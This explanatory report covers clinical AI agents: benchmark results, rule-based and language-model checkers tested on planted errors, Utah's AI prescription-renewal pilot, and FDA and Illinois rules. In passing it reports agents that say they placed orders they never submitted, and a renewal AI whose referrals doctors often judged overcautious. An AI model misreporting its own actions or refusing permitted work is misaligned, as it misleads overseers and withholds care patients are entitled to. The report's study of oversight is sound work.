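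False alarms would be a much bigger problem if a hospital sent blocked actions to a doctor instead of back to the agent. The 595 blocks came from 546 episodes, so the doctor would receive more than one referral per task on average, and two out of three would be false alarms. Frequent false alarms from drug alerts have already led doctors to override them routinely.

About half of the rules' false alarms (63 of 125) came from one rule, which rejects any claim about a status that nobody has written a check for. Denying by default is sensible for safety, and a hospital could reduce these false alarms by writing the missing checks. Only 11% of the rules' blocks were justified for Claude Sonnet 5.5, which made the fewest serious errors, while 73% were justified for Gemma-4-31B.

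### Errors that rules and models each miss

Catch rates were much higher in a test with planted errors. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) started with correct runs of MedAgentBench, a widely used set of 300 tasks in a simulated health record, and of some added medication tasks. Ghafouri then made 416 copies, each with one error. Six language models and a rule-based program examined the finished runs.

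| Planted error | Caught by rules | Caught by a majority of the models |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 100% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or too low | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 30% | 100% |
| Laboratory result ignored | 100% | 85% |
| Required laboratory check skipped | 100% | 95% |
| Reported value contradicts the record | 70% | 35% |
| Action reported but never submitted | 100% | 90% |
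| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 0% | 100% |
| All errors | 71% | 87% |

Rules and models together caught 97%, because each caught errors the other missed. Adding more models helped much less, since they mostly made the same mistakes. The models also needed to see the data the agent had received from the record. When Ghafouri showed them only the agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct runs and could not tell faulty runs from correct ones. A medical version of one model did worse than the general version and missed four of nine tenfold overdoses.

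Ghafouri's 97% is based on errors that a check flagged, whereas the Charité's one third is based on errors that remained in the record after the agent had revised its work. The errors also differ, because a tenfold dose contradicts the record, while a wrong statement copied from an outside letter agrees with part of it.

Even an accurate checker produces mostly false alarms when errors are rare. Ghafouri calculates that only 25% of the best model's warnings would be real if 1% of runs contained an error, and 63% if 5% did. The study can't estimate how often the rules raise false alarms, because every correct run it used had already passed them.

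Many safety requirements are also too vague for a fixed rule. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) judged that fixed rules could enforce 34 of 57 requirements (60%) for an assistant working in MedAgentBench's record. Most of those needed only a simple measure, such as testing the details of a request before carrying it out or making the user confirm it. Language models had written the requirements, so the share might differ for a hospital's own list.

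### Reading and writing in simulated records

When researchers introduced MedAgentBench in 2025, most models did worse on tasks that changed the record than on tasks that only looked up information. The best overall score was about 70%, according to *Medmarks* (2026). By July 2026, *Cura 1T* (2026) reported 94.0% for a specialised healthcare model and 93.7% for the best general-purpose model.

The model completed 94% of the tasks overall, so the gap between its success rates on reading and writing can't be very large. Five of the ten task types can involve a write. If every failure fell on those five types, the model would still have completed 88% of their tasks.

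But the benchmark is a lenient test of write actions. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Order*, point out that MedAgentBench never carries out an agent's order. It checks whether the request is readable and then reports success, even if a real server would have refused it. Mantravadi, Rajgarhia and colleagues (2026), in *World Feedback for Clinical Agents*, found that an agent that did nothing would pass 41.7% of the tasks in the first two versions, because many patients needed no order. They built a corrected version, on which an agent that does nothing passes 8.9% of tasks and GPT-5.5 scored 78.7%. GPT-5.5 failed every task of two types that required ordering a drug by its exact code, which a hospital's ordering screen would normally supply from a list.

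Agents can also act differently when they repeat the same task. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran identical tasks five times with two small models. At the more random of two settings, the larger model placed an order in at least one run for 43 tasks. For 26 of those tasks, it placed no order in at least one other run. Large models are probably more consistent, but a hospital can't confirm this by testing an agent only once per task.

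*PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) uses longer tasks and checks what ends up in the record. It adapts 100 real consultations, which take about 27 steps on average. In May 2026, the best of 12 models, GPT-5.5, completed 46% of the tasks on a single attempt and 28% on all three attempts. Newer models have since overtaken GPT-5.5, so current scores are probably higher.

Across the 12 models, half of the failed checkpoints involved clinical reasoning, 19% placing orders, 18% documentation and 12% finding data. Writing (orders and documentation) accounted for about three times as many failures as finding data, although these shares also depend on how many checkpoints of each kind the tasks contained. Agents that operate software with a mouse and keyboard show a similar weakness. In *MedUIGym* (2026), tasks that combined reading a chart, deciding on treatment and documenting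 it remained difficult for all kinds of models tested.

The base model behind *Cura 1T* often chose the right action but left out a required field or used a wrong code, so the server rejected the order. Further training fixed much of this problem. In *PhysicianBench*, the most common failure in placing orders was naming the correct order in the note but never creating it. An approval step offers little protection here, because there is no draft order to approve, and a doctor who reads the note may assume that the test has already been ordered.

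## Utah's move towards prescription renewals without prior review

Utah plans to let an AI system renew real prescriptions without a doctor's prior approval, much as the radiology agents wrote to a simulated record. Doctronic, a company with a medical chatbot and a network of telehealth doctors, renews prescriptions there under an agreement with the state. At first, doctors approve every renewal before the pharmacy receives it. Later they review renewals afterwards, and finally they check only a sample. The pilot is now at level A2 on Liu and Liu's scale and would move to A3 when prior review ends.

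The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, founded in 2024, oversees the pilot. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office can set a rule aside for one company for a limited time, mainly to gather evidence on whether the rule should change. The office, the state's licensing division and Doctronic signed their agreement in October 2025, and The Salt Lake Tribune (2026) reported that renewals began that December.

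### What the patient does and what the software checks

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. Although it is titled a draft, all three parties signed it. It lists 192 drugs in nine classes, from vitamins and cough remedies to antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners, and excludes controlled substances. The software may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but may not start a new drug or change a dose.

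Suppose the woman with the blood-pressure tablets lives in Utah and tries Doctronic instead of waiting for her clinic. She creates an account, proves her identity through an outside verification service and uploads a photograph of her pill bottle. The software reads the drug and dose from the label and checks that the name is hers. It then queries Surescripts, a national network of prescription records. If Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a doctor.

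Otherwise, the software asks her what she takes the tablets for, whether they work, and whether she has had side effects, new illnesses or new allergies. It also asks whether she has had the blood tests she was due, and which other medicines and supplements she takes. According to Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program*, the system also screens for interactions using a commercial drug database.

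This interview might do better than a doctor who only reads the chart, because the woman can mention the ibuprofen she bought for her knee. Her potassium level is harder to find out this way, because she can tell the software that she had a blood test but may not know the result.

If nothing raises a concern, the renewal can go to the patient's pharmacy. The software has to refer the patient to a doctor if their answers conflict, the case is too complex, or they may be having a complication from the drug. Patients can also ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can send it to one of Doctronic's doctors. A language model also reviews every conversation, and its review would be the only check on most renewals once doctors look at just a sample.

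Medical Economics (2026) reports that patients whose requests the AI does not clear can have a free video visit with a doctor. A renewal costs $4, which Doctronic says covers identity verification and the retrieval of medical records. The signed agreement required Doctronic to pay for the identity check, so the pilot's terms or practice may have changed since October 2025.

### How review is supposed to shrink

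Legion Health, a company that renews psychiatric prescriptions, has a separate agreement with the state. The Utah Department of Commerce, which the AI office belongs to, has published its main terms. The two plans look alike but differ in how a company earns less supervision:

| Stage | Doctronic, as signed | Legion Health |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors review before sending | First 250 patients; no numerical pass mark | First 250 requests; agreement above 98% |
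| Doctors review every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients; no numerical pass mark | Next 1,000 requests; agreement above 99% |
| Doctors review a sample | 5%–10% of renewals each month | Random sample each month |

Published accounts differ on Doctronic's middle stage. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will sample 10% of cases. The agreement requires doctors to review every decision for the next 1,000 patients, and sampling starts only after that. The 10% figure is probably the upper end of the range for the final stage.

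Accounts of the first stage also differ, and this disagreement is harder to settle. The signed text requires prior review for the first 250 patients in total, and *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), an analysis in *JAMA Health Forum*, describes the requirement the same way. Medical Economics wrote in January that doctors would review the first 250 decisions in each drug class. In April, Deseret News (2026) reported that the system had to refill at least 250 prescriptions in all nine classes before it could move on, and had not yet done so.

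The stricter version is probably in force. The office's director can amend Doctronic's plan in writing. Patients had made 2,317 requests by the end of September 2026, so the pilot had passed 250 patients by then unless they averaged more than nine requests each. Yet a licensed practitioner was still authorizing every request in early November, according to Tanner's account of state regulation.

It is not clear whether each class can move on separately or all nine have to wait for the slowest. Nine classes of 250 make 2,250 renewals, and the AI had completed fewer than 600 by September. At that pace, reaching 250 in every class would take almost three years, even if renewals were spread evenly. The agreement ran for twelve months from October 2025 and allows one extension of up to twelve more. A popular class such as blood-pressure drugs could pass 250 fairly soon, but the blood-thinner class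 has only five drugs on the list and could take much longer.

Legion's written thresholds are strict. The AI can disagree with the reviewing doctors at most four times in 250 requests to exceed 98% agreement, and at most nine times in the next 1,000. These samples are still small enough that a system with a true agreement rate of 97% would pass the first test by chance about one time in eight. Legion's software must also stop and call a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy, and it may not renew antipsychotics or benzodiazepines.

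The state's agreement with Doctronic lists matching doctors' decisions as a benchmark but sets no figure. The state told the medical board that the company must show "consistent safety" before prior review ends, so officials will have to judge when it has met that standard.

### What the agreement rates measure

The state published results for the pilot's first five months in May 2026. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. When it recommended renewal, the first reviewing doctor agreed 91% of the time. If that doctor did not agree, a second one looked at the case, and in 97% of the recommended renewals at least one of the two found renewal appropriate. Applied to 1,000 imaginary cases, the percentages work out like this:

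| What happened | Cases |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal and the first doctor agreed | 655 |
| First doctor did not agree, but the second did | 43 |
| Neither doctor agreed | 22 |
| AI referred the case and the doctor thought this was right | 193 |
| AI referred the case and the doctor thought it overcautious | 87 |

The company has publicly quoted the 97% figure as its AI's rate of agreement with human doctors. But the second doctor reviewed only cases where the first had objected, so a second opinion could only raise the figure. If both doctors had decided by tossing a coin, this method would still have produced an agreement rate of 75%.

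If the second doctor had reviewed all 720 recommended renewals and been as willing to approve them as the first, she would also have accepted 655. She accepted 43 of the 65 that the first doctor did not, so she would have accepted 612 of the others. Both doctors would then have approved 612 of 720, or 85%. The agreement rate for the same renewals could therefore be 85%, 91% or 97%, depending on whether the state counted approval by both doctors, by one doctor alone or by either. The 91% is the most straightforward figure, and it is below the 98% that Legion has to exceed.

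TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the first doctors who objected to a renewal wanted more information, such as laboratory results to confirm that the drug was still suitable. Their objections did not necessarily mean that the renewal was wrong. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides prepared for the medical board, reports that reviewers agree with the AI about as often as with each other. This is a reasonable defence of the 91%, since no system could agree perfectly with doctors who disagree. It doesn't establish that the AI is as safe as a doctor, because both reviewers worked from the answers the AI had collected. Like the doctors who read g-AMIE's interviews, they could not know how the patient would have answered a question the software never asked.

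Using agreement as evidence of safety has a more basic problem. The doctors were reviewing a recommendation the AI had already made, so a doctor who approved everything without reading it would produce an agreement rate of 100%. If doctors object to 90 of 1,000 recommended renewals, the agreement rate is 91%. Perhaps 10 of the renewals were wrong and the doctors caught them all, so no errors reached a pharmacy and the other 80 objections were unnecessary. The rate would also be 91% if 150 renewals were wrong and the doctors caught 60 of them and raised 30 unnecessary objections, which would let 90 errors reach a pharmacy.

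The reviewers in the five-month data were also Doctronic's own doctors, and the company needs good agreement figures to move to the next stage. The doctors may have been conscientious, but a stronger test would have independent doctors decide from the interviews without seeing the AI's recommendation, and would include some interviews with planted errors. The state has started an independent evaluation, but it is unclear from the published descriptions whether the evaluators will see the AI's answer first.

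The 69% agreement on referrals is the result most likely to lead to changes in the system. Doctors considered the other 31% overcautious, and Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. Ideally, this would approve all 87 renewals in the table that were referred unnecessarily and none of the 193 that needed referral, but in practice it would probably approve some of each. The AI office has said it is in no hurry to reduce overcaution.

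### The thirteen renewals both doctors rejected

On 22 October 2026, the public radio station KUER published figures that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project had obtained and that Doctronic had reported to the state. According to the summary in Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), patients made 2,317 refill requests from January through September, and the AI completed fewer than 600. Of the renewals that doctors reviewed, 13 raised safety concerns and led two doctors to disagree with the AI.

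Fewer than 600 of 2,317 is under 26%, far below the 72% of cases in which the AI recommended renewal in the first five months. The two percentages probably have different denominators. Some requests may have ended before the AI made a recommendation, for example because the drug was not on the list, the identity check failed or the patient gave up.

If all 13 were among the completed renewals, they made up more than 2.2% of them, close to the 3% that neither doctor accepted in the earlier data. These cases do not prove that 13 patients would have been harmed. Earlier in the pilot, the company had rated the risk in its disagreement cases as minor-to-moderate at worst, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page, and the company reports no adverse events. When KUER published those figures, the state had no independent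 check of them, and ten volunteer clinicians were only beginning their review.

The 13 are still the best available clue to what prior review contributes, because a doctor had the chance to stop each one before it reached the pharmacy. At a rate of 2.2%, the next 1,000 renewals would include about 22 like them. In the middle stage, doctors would find these only after the pharmacy had received the prescription, which might be too late to cancel it. If doctors reviewed only a 5% to 10% sample, they would see one or two of the 22.

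### What a clean record can show

Suppose the first 250 renewals contain no serious error at all. That would be good news, but it would leave room for a fairly high error rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent renewals is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The highest rate that a clean record leaves open, at 95% confidence, is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

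p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

| Renewals with no serious error | Highest rate not ruled out | Serious errors at that rate per 100,000 renewals |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | About 1,200 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | About 240 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | About 100 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate could be far lower. But to be confident of fewer than one serious error in 1,000 renewals, a state would need about 3,000 cases without a serious error, which is more than the two review stages in the signed agreement provide.

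The calculation assumes that the reviewers recognise every serious error. If they catch only a third, as the physicians in Biro's message simulation did, finding none in 250 renewals would be compatible with a true serious-error rate of about 3.6%. Better reviewing would therefore strengthen the evidence as well as protect the patients in the pilot.

It also treats all renewals as equally risky, though an error with vitamin D is unlikely to hurt anyone and an error with a blood thinner might cause a fatal bleed. If only 10 of the first 250 patients take a blood thinner, the error rate for those drugs could be as high as 26% even if all 10 renewals are correct. This is a strong argument for requiring 250 cases in each class. Even with 250 correct renewals, the error rate for blood thinners could be as high as 1.2%, however well the software did with the other eight classes.

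Changes to the software also weaken the evidence. The agreement provides for regular updates and for using clinical outcomes to train the AI further. The company also adjusted the system to refer fewer patients, so the renewals that doctors reviewed before that change are only a rough guide to how the system performs afterwards. The adjustment affects the borderline cases where errors seem most likely.

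Sampling can catch a new fault, but it may take months. If an update caused a serious error in one renewal in 500 and Doctronic handled 1,000 renewals a month, two patients a month would receive a wrong prescription. A 5% to 10% sample would include one of these errors every five to ten months on average, after 10 to 20 patients had been affected. A complaint from a patient or pharmacist might expose the fault sooner.

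### The medical board asks for a suspension

In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter calling on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They wrote that they had learned of it only after it had started. Their main clinical objection was that each refill requires a fresh judgment about dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. Without that judgment, a patient could stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

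The state replied the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials declined to suspend the pilot, saying it was already operating "at the standard of care" because a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. They pointed out that several medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch and that the state could cancel the pilot at any time. They also complained that the board, which only advises the department, should have agreed on its letter in a public meeting.

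This answer addressed the present stage better than it addressed the board's objection, which was largely about what happens when doctors stop reviewing each renewal. Alan Smith, the board's chair, later told the Associated Press that blood thinners on the list, for example, can become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). He often finds that a patient's condition has changed after six months. In June the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internists, urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

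Relations between the office and the board have improved somewhat since April. They have formed a joint working group, and the state has invited the board to examine the pilot's data and help assess about 40 new proposals. An outside security test found that people trying to trick the system might exploit weaknesses in it. Officials concluded that existing safeguards make harm to ordinary users unlikely and that hard limits prevent the release of controlled drugs.

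### Whether the AI needs the patient's record

Surescripts can show that the woman's pharmacy dispensed her tablets in March, but it does not reliably show her last potassium result, a new diagnosis of kidney disease or a hospital doctor's note telling her to stop taking the tablets. In its May *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy weighed whether Doctronic should have to obtain the patient's health record before renewing any prescription.

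The strictest option would have allowed a renewal only if the software could retrieve the record or the patient accepted a free telehealth appointment. The office recommended a softer rule that requires Doctronic to suggest one of these steps on a patient's first or second visit. If the patient declines both, Doctronic records the reason and can still renew the drug. The office rejected a third option, which was to leave the terms unchanged.

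The office's best argument was about access. About 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and a strict rule might shut out many of the people the pilot could help most. The office also cited an estimate that links about 125,000 American deaths a year to patients not taking their medicines as prescribed. No one knows how many lapses in treatment Doctronic prevents, and early in the pilot the office acknowledged that it had no robust evidence of benefits.

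Officials also argued that other routes to a renewal rely on equally little information. A Utah pharmacist can provide an emergency refill based on the pharmacy's own records, and telehealth doctors often renew drugs for patients whose records they have never seen. But the memorandum also describes the limits of this comparison. A patient's history matters most in long-term illness, and a typed interview includes neither the examination an emergency doctor can do nor the memory of a pharmacist who knows the patient.

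The weakest part of the case is the claim that the drug list already excludes medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. The signed list includes levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone, and sacubitril-valsartan, a heart failure drug. Both require blood tests for safe use, as Nonalgorithmic notes. The office's own proposals also undercut the claim, since it wanted recent blood tests on file for patients taking chlorthalidone, a common blood-pressure drug, and current laboratory values before the system released any of three blood thinners. It is hard to see how Doctronic could meet those conditions for a patient who had declined to share her record, unless she supplied the results herself or went to a doctor.

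The proposed rules for blood thinners otherwise match review to risk well. The software would ask patients about unusual bruising, black stools, new painkillers and planned operations, and any "yes" would send the case to a doctor. The first supply would last 30 days, and the patient would have to see a doctor at about 90 days and twice a year after that. The office also wanted to remove flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list. By July the state had removed a drug of that kind, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

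Jaiswal, Gorijavolu, Hernandez-Boussard and Celi argued for fuller access to patient records in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in August. Their objection, as quoted by Nonalgorithmic, was that "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." For example, a rule that refers patients with high potassium to a doctor is useless if the software has no potassium result. Keeping prior review would not help unless the doctor could also open the patient's record.

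The memorandum's account of ordinary practice is also hard to reconcile with the state's letter to the board two weeks earlier, in which officials treated a doctor's review of each renewal as proof that the pilot was safe. In the memorandum, they observed that doctors covering a refill queue often approve requests with little individual review, as the Mayo Clinic's approval figures also suggest. If doctors usually review renewals this way, ending prior review would harm patients less than the board fears. But the agreement rates from the first stage would then be weaker evidence that the AI is ready to work alone, because they depend on the same kind of review. Officials can't rely fully on both arguments unless Doctronic's reviewers are more careful than most.

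### Who answers for a wrong renewal

If a doctor at the woman's clinic renews the wrong drug, the woman can complain to the licensing board or sue the doctor. In the pilot's first stage, a doctor still approves each renewal. Once sampling begins, no doctor will have looked at 90% to 95% of the renewals the AI issues.

Those renewals can still carry a doctor's name. Under the agreement, the licensing division will not discipline a Doctronic provider merely for being the named prescriber on renewals that rely on the AI, as long as the provider has no direct contact with the patient. It would be unfair to punish a doctor for a decision she never saw, but a patient who reads a doctor's name on the label could easily assume that the doctor had considered the case. Cigna's patients might have assumed the same from the signature on a denial letter.

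The state has suspended some of its licensing rules for the pilot, but patients keep their right to sue. Doctronic's terms of service were a more immediate obstacle to claims. In May the office found that they ruled out liability for malpractice, denied that any doctor–patient relationship existed and capped each claim at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. At $4 a renewal, the cap would be $200 unless a patient had more than 50 renewals in six months. The office proposed deleting the first two provisions for renewals and lifting the cap.

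The state's slides list updated terms among the improvements to the pilot, but the article by Jaiswal and her co-authors still described terms that deny the relationship, cap damages and send disputes to individual arbitration. The article may be based on an earlier version. Doctronic carries malpractice insurance for its AI, which should help pay a successful claim but doesn't determine who was at fault. Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy, says in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that courts have not settled that question, mostly because no one has brought it before them.

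An injured patient could also have difficulty proving what happened. The agreement exempts the AI from telehealth providers' usual duty to keep a medical record and make it available to the patient, but it requires Doctronic to log every decision point for review. Giving patients access to that log from the start would be simpler than leaving them to obtain it through a lawsuit.

### More companies and first prescriptions

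By October 2026, Utah had gone well beyond one renewal service. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists pilots by Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August AI, and reports that the health systems Intermountain and University of Utah Health have signed on. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that the newest projects cover renewals, acne care and physical therapy after childbirth, and that the state has brought in outside evaluators.

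The acne pilot allows an AI system to issue a patient's first prescription, which Doctronic's agreement forbids. KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) reports that doctors must still review every case. The reviewer has more to decide with a first prescription than with a renewal, because nobody has yet established the diagnosis or learned how the patient tolerates the drug. But acne is rarely urgent, so waiting for a doctor should do little harm.

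Mello had warned of "scope creep", in which officials approve a narrow use of AI that soon becomes much wider. Utah's scope has widened before Doctronic has finished its first stage. Doctronic hopes to add drugs to its list, including the GLP-1 medicines for diabetes, and has talked to regulators in Arizona. In its slides for the medical board, Utah raised the longer-term possibility of licensing AI systems somewhat as it licenses physicians, with the Food and Drug Administration evaluating their training.

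The removal of prior review is less certain than the growth in pilots. Neither the middle stage of Doctronic's plan nor the sampling that follows would count as meaningful review under Utah's draft bill of November 2026. If the state applied the bill's definition to prescription renewals, it would have to exempt the pilot or keep requiring a doctor to review every renewal before it is issued.

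## What American and European law require when software acts

Utah can waive its own licensing rules for Doctronic, but not federal law on medical devices. That law treats software meant to diagnose or treat disease as a device unless an exemption applies, and many devices need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before anyone may sell them. The exemption most relevant to AI drafts depends on whether a health professional can check the basis of the software's recommendation.

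### Four tests for decision support

The exemption dates from December 2016, when the 21st Century Cures Act became law. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's official guidance on it. In the current version, dated 29 January, FDA (2026) interprets four tests, and software has to pass all of them to escape regulation as a device. Applied to an agent that drafts the blood-pressure renewal, they come out roughly like this:

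| Test | What the exemption demands | The drafted renewal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The software does not analyse medical images, raw test signals or patterns from sensors | Passes |
| 2 | It displays, analyses or prints medical information | Passes |
| 3 | It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional | Doubtful, because the draft is one specific treatment |
| 4 | It enables the professional to review the basis of the recommendation independently, so that she does not rely mainly on the software | Depends on what the screen shows |

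The first two tests concern the software's inputs. A program fails if it turns a laboratory instrument's raw signal into a potassium level. Reading "potassium 4.0" in the patient's record counts as using ordinary medical information, so most language-model agents that work from charts should pass both tests.

For the third test, the FDA looks for software that informs a professional's judgment without replacing or directing it. Order sets to choose from, reminders that a test is due, warnings about drug interactions and ranked lists of treatments all qualify. A recommendation for a single, specific treatment does not qualify, and an order for one tablet at one dose looks very much like one.

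The fourth test is the part of American device law that comes closest to addressing the approval step. The FDA recommends that makers identify the intended users and patients, list the data the software uses, and describe in plain language how they developed and validated the algorithm. It also recommends that the output show the relevant facts about the individual patient, including any missing or unexpected data.

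One of the FDA's examples, a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram, fails because the doctor can't see which information from the record it considered or which variables influenced the result. It fails even though its maker trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites and the decision is not urgent. A program that ranks depression treatments fails partly because the doctor can't open the full reports of the studies behind the ranking.

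A language model can easily write a paragraph explaining why it drafted a renewal, but that paragraph may not give the "basis" of the recommendation, because a model's account of its reasons may not match what actually determined its output. A list of the chart entries it used, with links, would be safer. If the potassium result were overdue, the screen should show that, as the Mayo Clinic's red crosses did. The fourth test would not reveal the patient's ibuprofen, because the software can't flag a drug as missing when it has no reason to expect it.

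The test also concerns what the maker intends the software to make possible. In its examples of exempt software, the FDA writes that the professional "is expected to have sufficient time and training" to understand the evidence. The maker doesn't have to show that the professional uses that time. The FDA says some developers may need usability testing. A developer could use such testing to see whether doctors catch planted errors, but the FDA doesn't ask for that.

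### What the FDA changed in January 2026

The FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on 6 January, then replaced that version with a slightly corrected one on 29 January. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) compare the 2022 and 6 January texts test by test in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*. They consider the changes to the third test the most significant, but a bit confusing.

In 2022 the FDA treated software that gave a doctor a single solution instead of a list as a device. Under the new text such software still fails the third test, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software passes the other tests. One example is a program that recommends a particular antibiotic. Another is a program that drafts a treatment plan, which may include drugs, for a patient with cognitive impairment, and a professional should then review,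 revise and finalize the plan. This second program is very close to an agent at level A2 on Liu and Liu's scale. Gonzalez and Newberger point out that the FDA can change its mind later, because it has not exempted these products from the device rules.

In practice, the software will often determine whether only one option is appropriate. In the FDA's example, a diagnostic program may show a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable". But a program that wrongly rated the correct diagnosis as highly improbable would also show a single answer. This arrangement best hides errors like the one in Biro's simulation, where a draft offered stomach-virus advice for a child in a diabetic emergency.

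The FDA also moved its discussion of automation bias from the third test to the fourth. When it judges whether a professional can review a recommendation independently, it now considers how automated the software is and how urgent the decision is. It says automation bias can lead professionals to follow wrong advice or to fail to act because the software gave no prompt. Designers of an approval step can easily overlook the second mistake, since a doctor can only approve or reject the drafts she receives.

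The 6 January version also removed nearly all references to time-critical decisions from the third test, and the 29 January correction deleted a leftover one. Software for urgent decisions now fails mainly under the fourth test, on the reasoning that the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. A program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart disease can benefit from the new leniency, but one that predicts a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours can't, and a sepsis alarm is still a device.

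Gonzalez and Newberger think this move changes nothing in practice, because urgent software already counted as a device. But the move does seem to close one possible loophole. The leniency for single recommendations applies only to software that meets the other tests, so it doesn't cover an urgent recommendation that fails the fourth test.

Whether a decision is time-critical depends on the patient's condition, not the doctor's workload. A doctor who clears 140 renewals at thirty seconds each has about as little time per case as she would in an emergency, but none of the renewals is a time-critical decision. On a natural reading of the guidance, the drafting software could pass even though its users have little time to review its drafts.

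According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics of the 2022 guidance, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, argued that it imposed conditions with no clear basis in the statute. FDA Commissioner Marty Makary said the new guidance would cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation, and the agency issued it without asking for public comment. Gonzalez and Newberger welcome parts of it but wonder whether the agency has put innovation ahead of patient safety to some extent. The guidance is not binding, so a court could read the statute more strictly or more loosely than the FDA does.

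### Devices that already act without approval

All four tests are written for software that makes a recommendation and a professional who decides. An agent at level A3 sends the renewal itself, so no professional receives a recommendation or reviews its basis. Such an agent would presumably be a device, although the FDA's examples don't include an agent that places orders. The guidance explicitly classifies software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers as a device.

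The FDA's response is less clear. PYMNTS's *States Move to License AI Doctors as the FDA Steps Back* relays an Associated Press report that the agency plans a hands-off approach to AI prescription tools for now. Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had sought the FDA's permission, and an FDA spokesperson said the agency had not authorized any AI chatbots.

If a doctor can review each recommendation, the vendor may not need evidence that the product is accurate before selling it. Otherwise, the vendor may have to go through FDA review. This gives vendors a reason to include a doctor that has little to do with whether she catches errors.

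Other companies have gone through the FDA with software that acts alone, and two kinds of product show what the agency accepts.

In April 2018 the FDA authorized IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, which looks for diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina that can cause blindness. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software analyzes the photographs without a doctor interpreting them first. If it detects more than mild disease, it recommends referral to an eye specialist. Otherwise, it recommends screening again in twelve months.

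In the trial behind the authorization, the software flagged 173 of 198 patients who had the disease (87.4%) and cleared 556 of 621 who did not (89.5%). Of the 581 patients it cleared, 25 (about 4%) had the disease. Without an approval step, the only relevant evidence is about the software's own accuracy. The FDA had that evidence from the trial, which took place in primary care clinics, where staff would use the product.

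Mistakes also have limited consequences. If the software wrongly flags a patient, the patient sees a specialist, who finds nothing. Patients whose retinopathy it misses should be screened again a year later, and the disease usually progresses slowly, though a few of them could lose sight in the meantime.

Automated insulin dosing is riskier. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, and software adjusts the flow of insulin from a pump. The FDA approved the first such system for people with type 1 diabetes, Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, in 2016. Too much insulin can kill within hours, and nobody can remove it from the body. By the usual criteria of severity and reversibility, a person ought to approve this action.

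But a system that adjusts the dose every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, including while the patient is asleep. Nobody could approve them all, and without automatic adjustment the pump would keep running at a preset rate while glucose falls. In a six-month trial published in 2019, 112 people used a later system, Control-IQ, and 56 used a pump and sensor without it. The share of time with glucose in the target range rose from 61% to 71% in the first group and stayed at 59% in the second. After adjustment, the difference was 11 percentage points, or about two and a half hours a day.

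People still control the system in other ways. A doctor prescribes it and chooses the settings, and the patient usually tells it about meals. The software works within dose limits, can reduce or stop insulin when it predicts low glucose, sounds alarms, and returns to a preset rate if it loses the sensor signal. In Liu and Liu's terms, this is bounded delegated action (A3), with some of the continuous adjustment they describe at A4.

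Both products perform a narrow task that researchers can test in one trial. Each also has a set fallback when its data are poor, such as asking for another photograph or returning to the preset rate. A language-model agent that renews 192 different drugs would need evidence for a much wider range of decisions, and its most dangerous errors may come from records that look complete. The two devices show that American law permits software to act alone, but they are weak evidence that a general-purpose agent could meet the same standard.

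### Therapy in Illinois

States regulate who may practise medicine or therapy, and Illinois has used that power to divide therapists' work into tasks that AI may do, tasks it may only draft, and tasks it may not be used for. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act took effect in August 2025, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation.

Under the Act, only licensed professionals may provide therapy, and nobody may offer it to the public through AI without a licensed professional. Therapists may use AI for administrative work such as scheduling and billing, and to help with records and notes. They need the client's written consent to record or transcribe a session for records or notes. AI may produce treatment plans and therapeutic recommendations only if a therapist reviews and approves them. It may not make independent therapeutic decisions, communicate therapeutically with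 clients, or detect their emotions or mental states.

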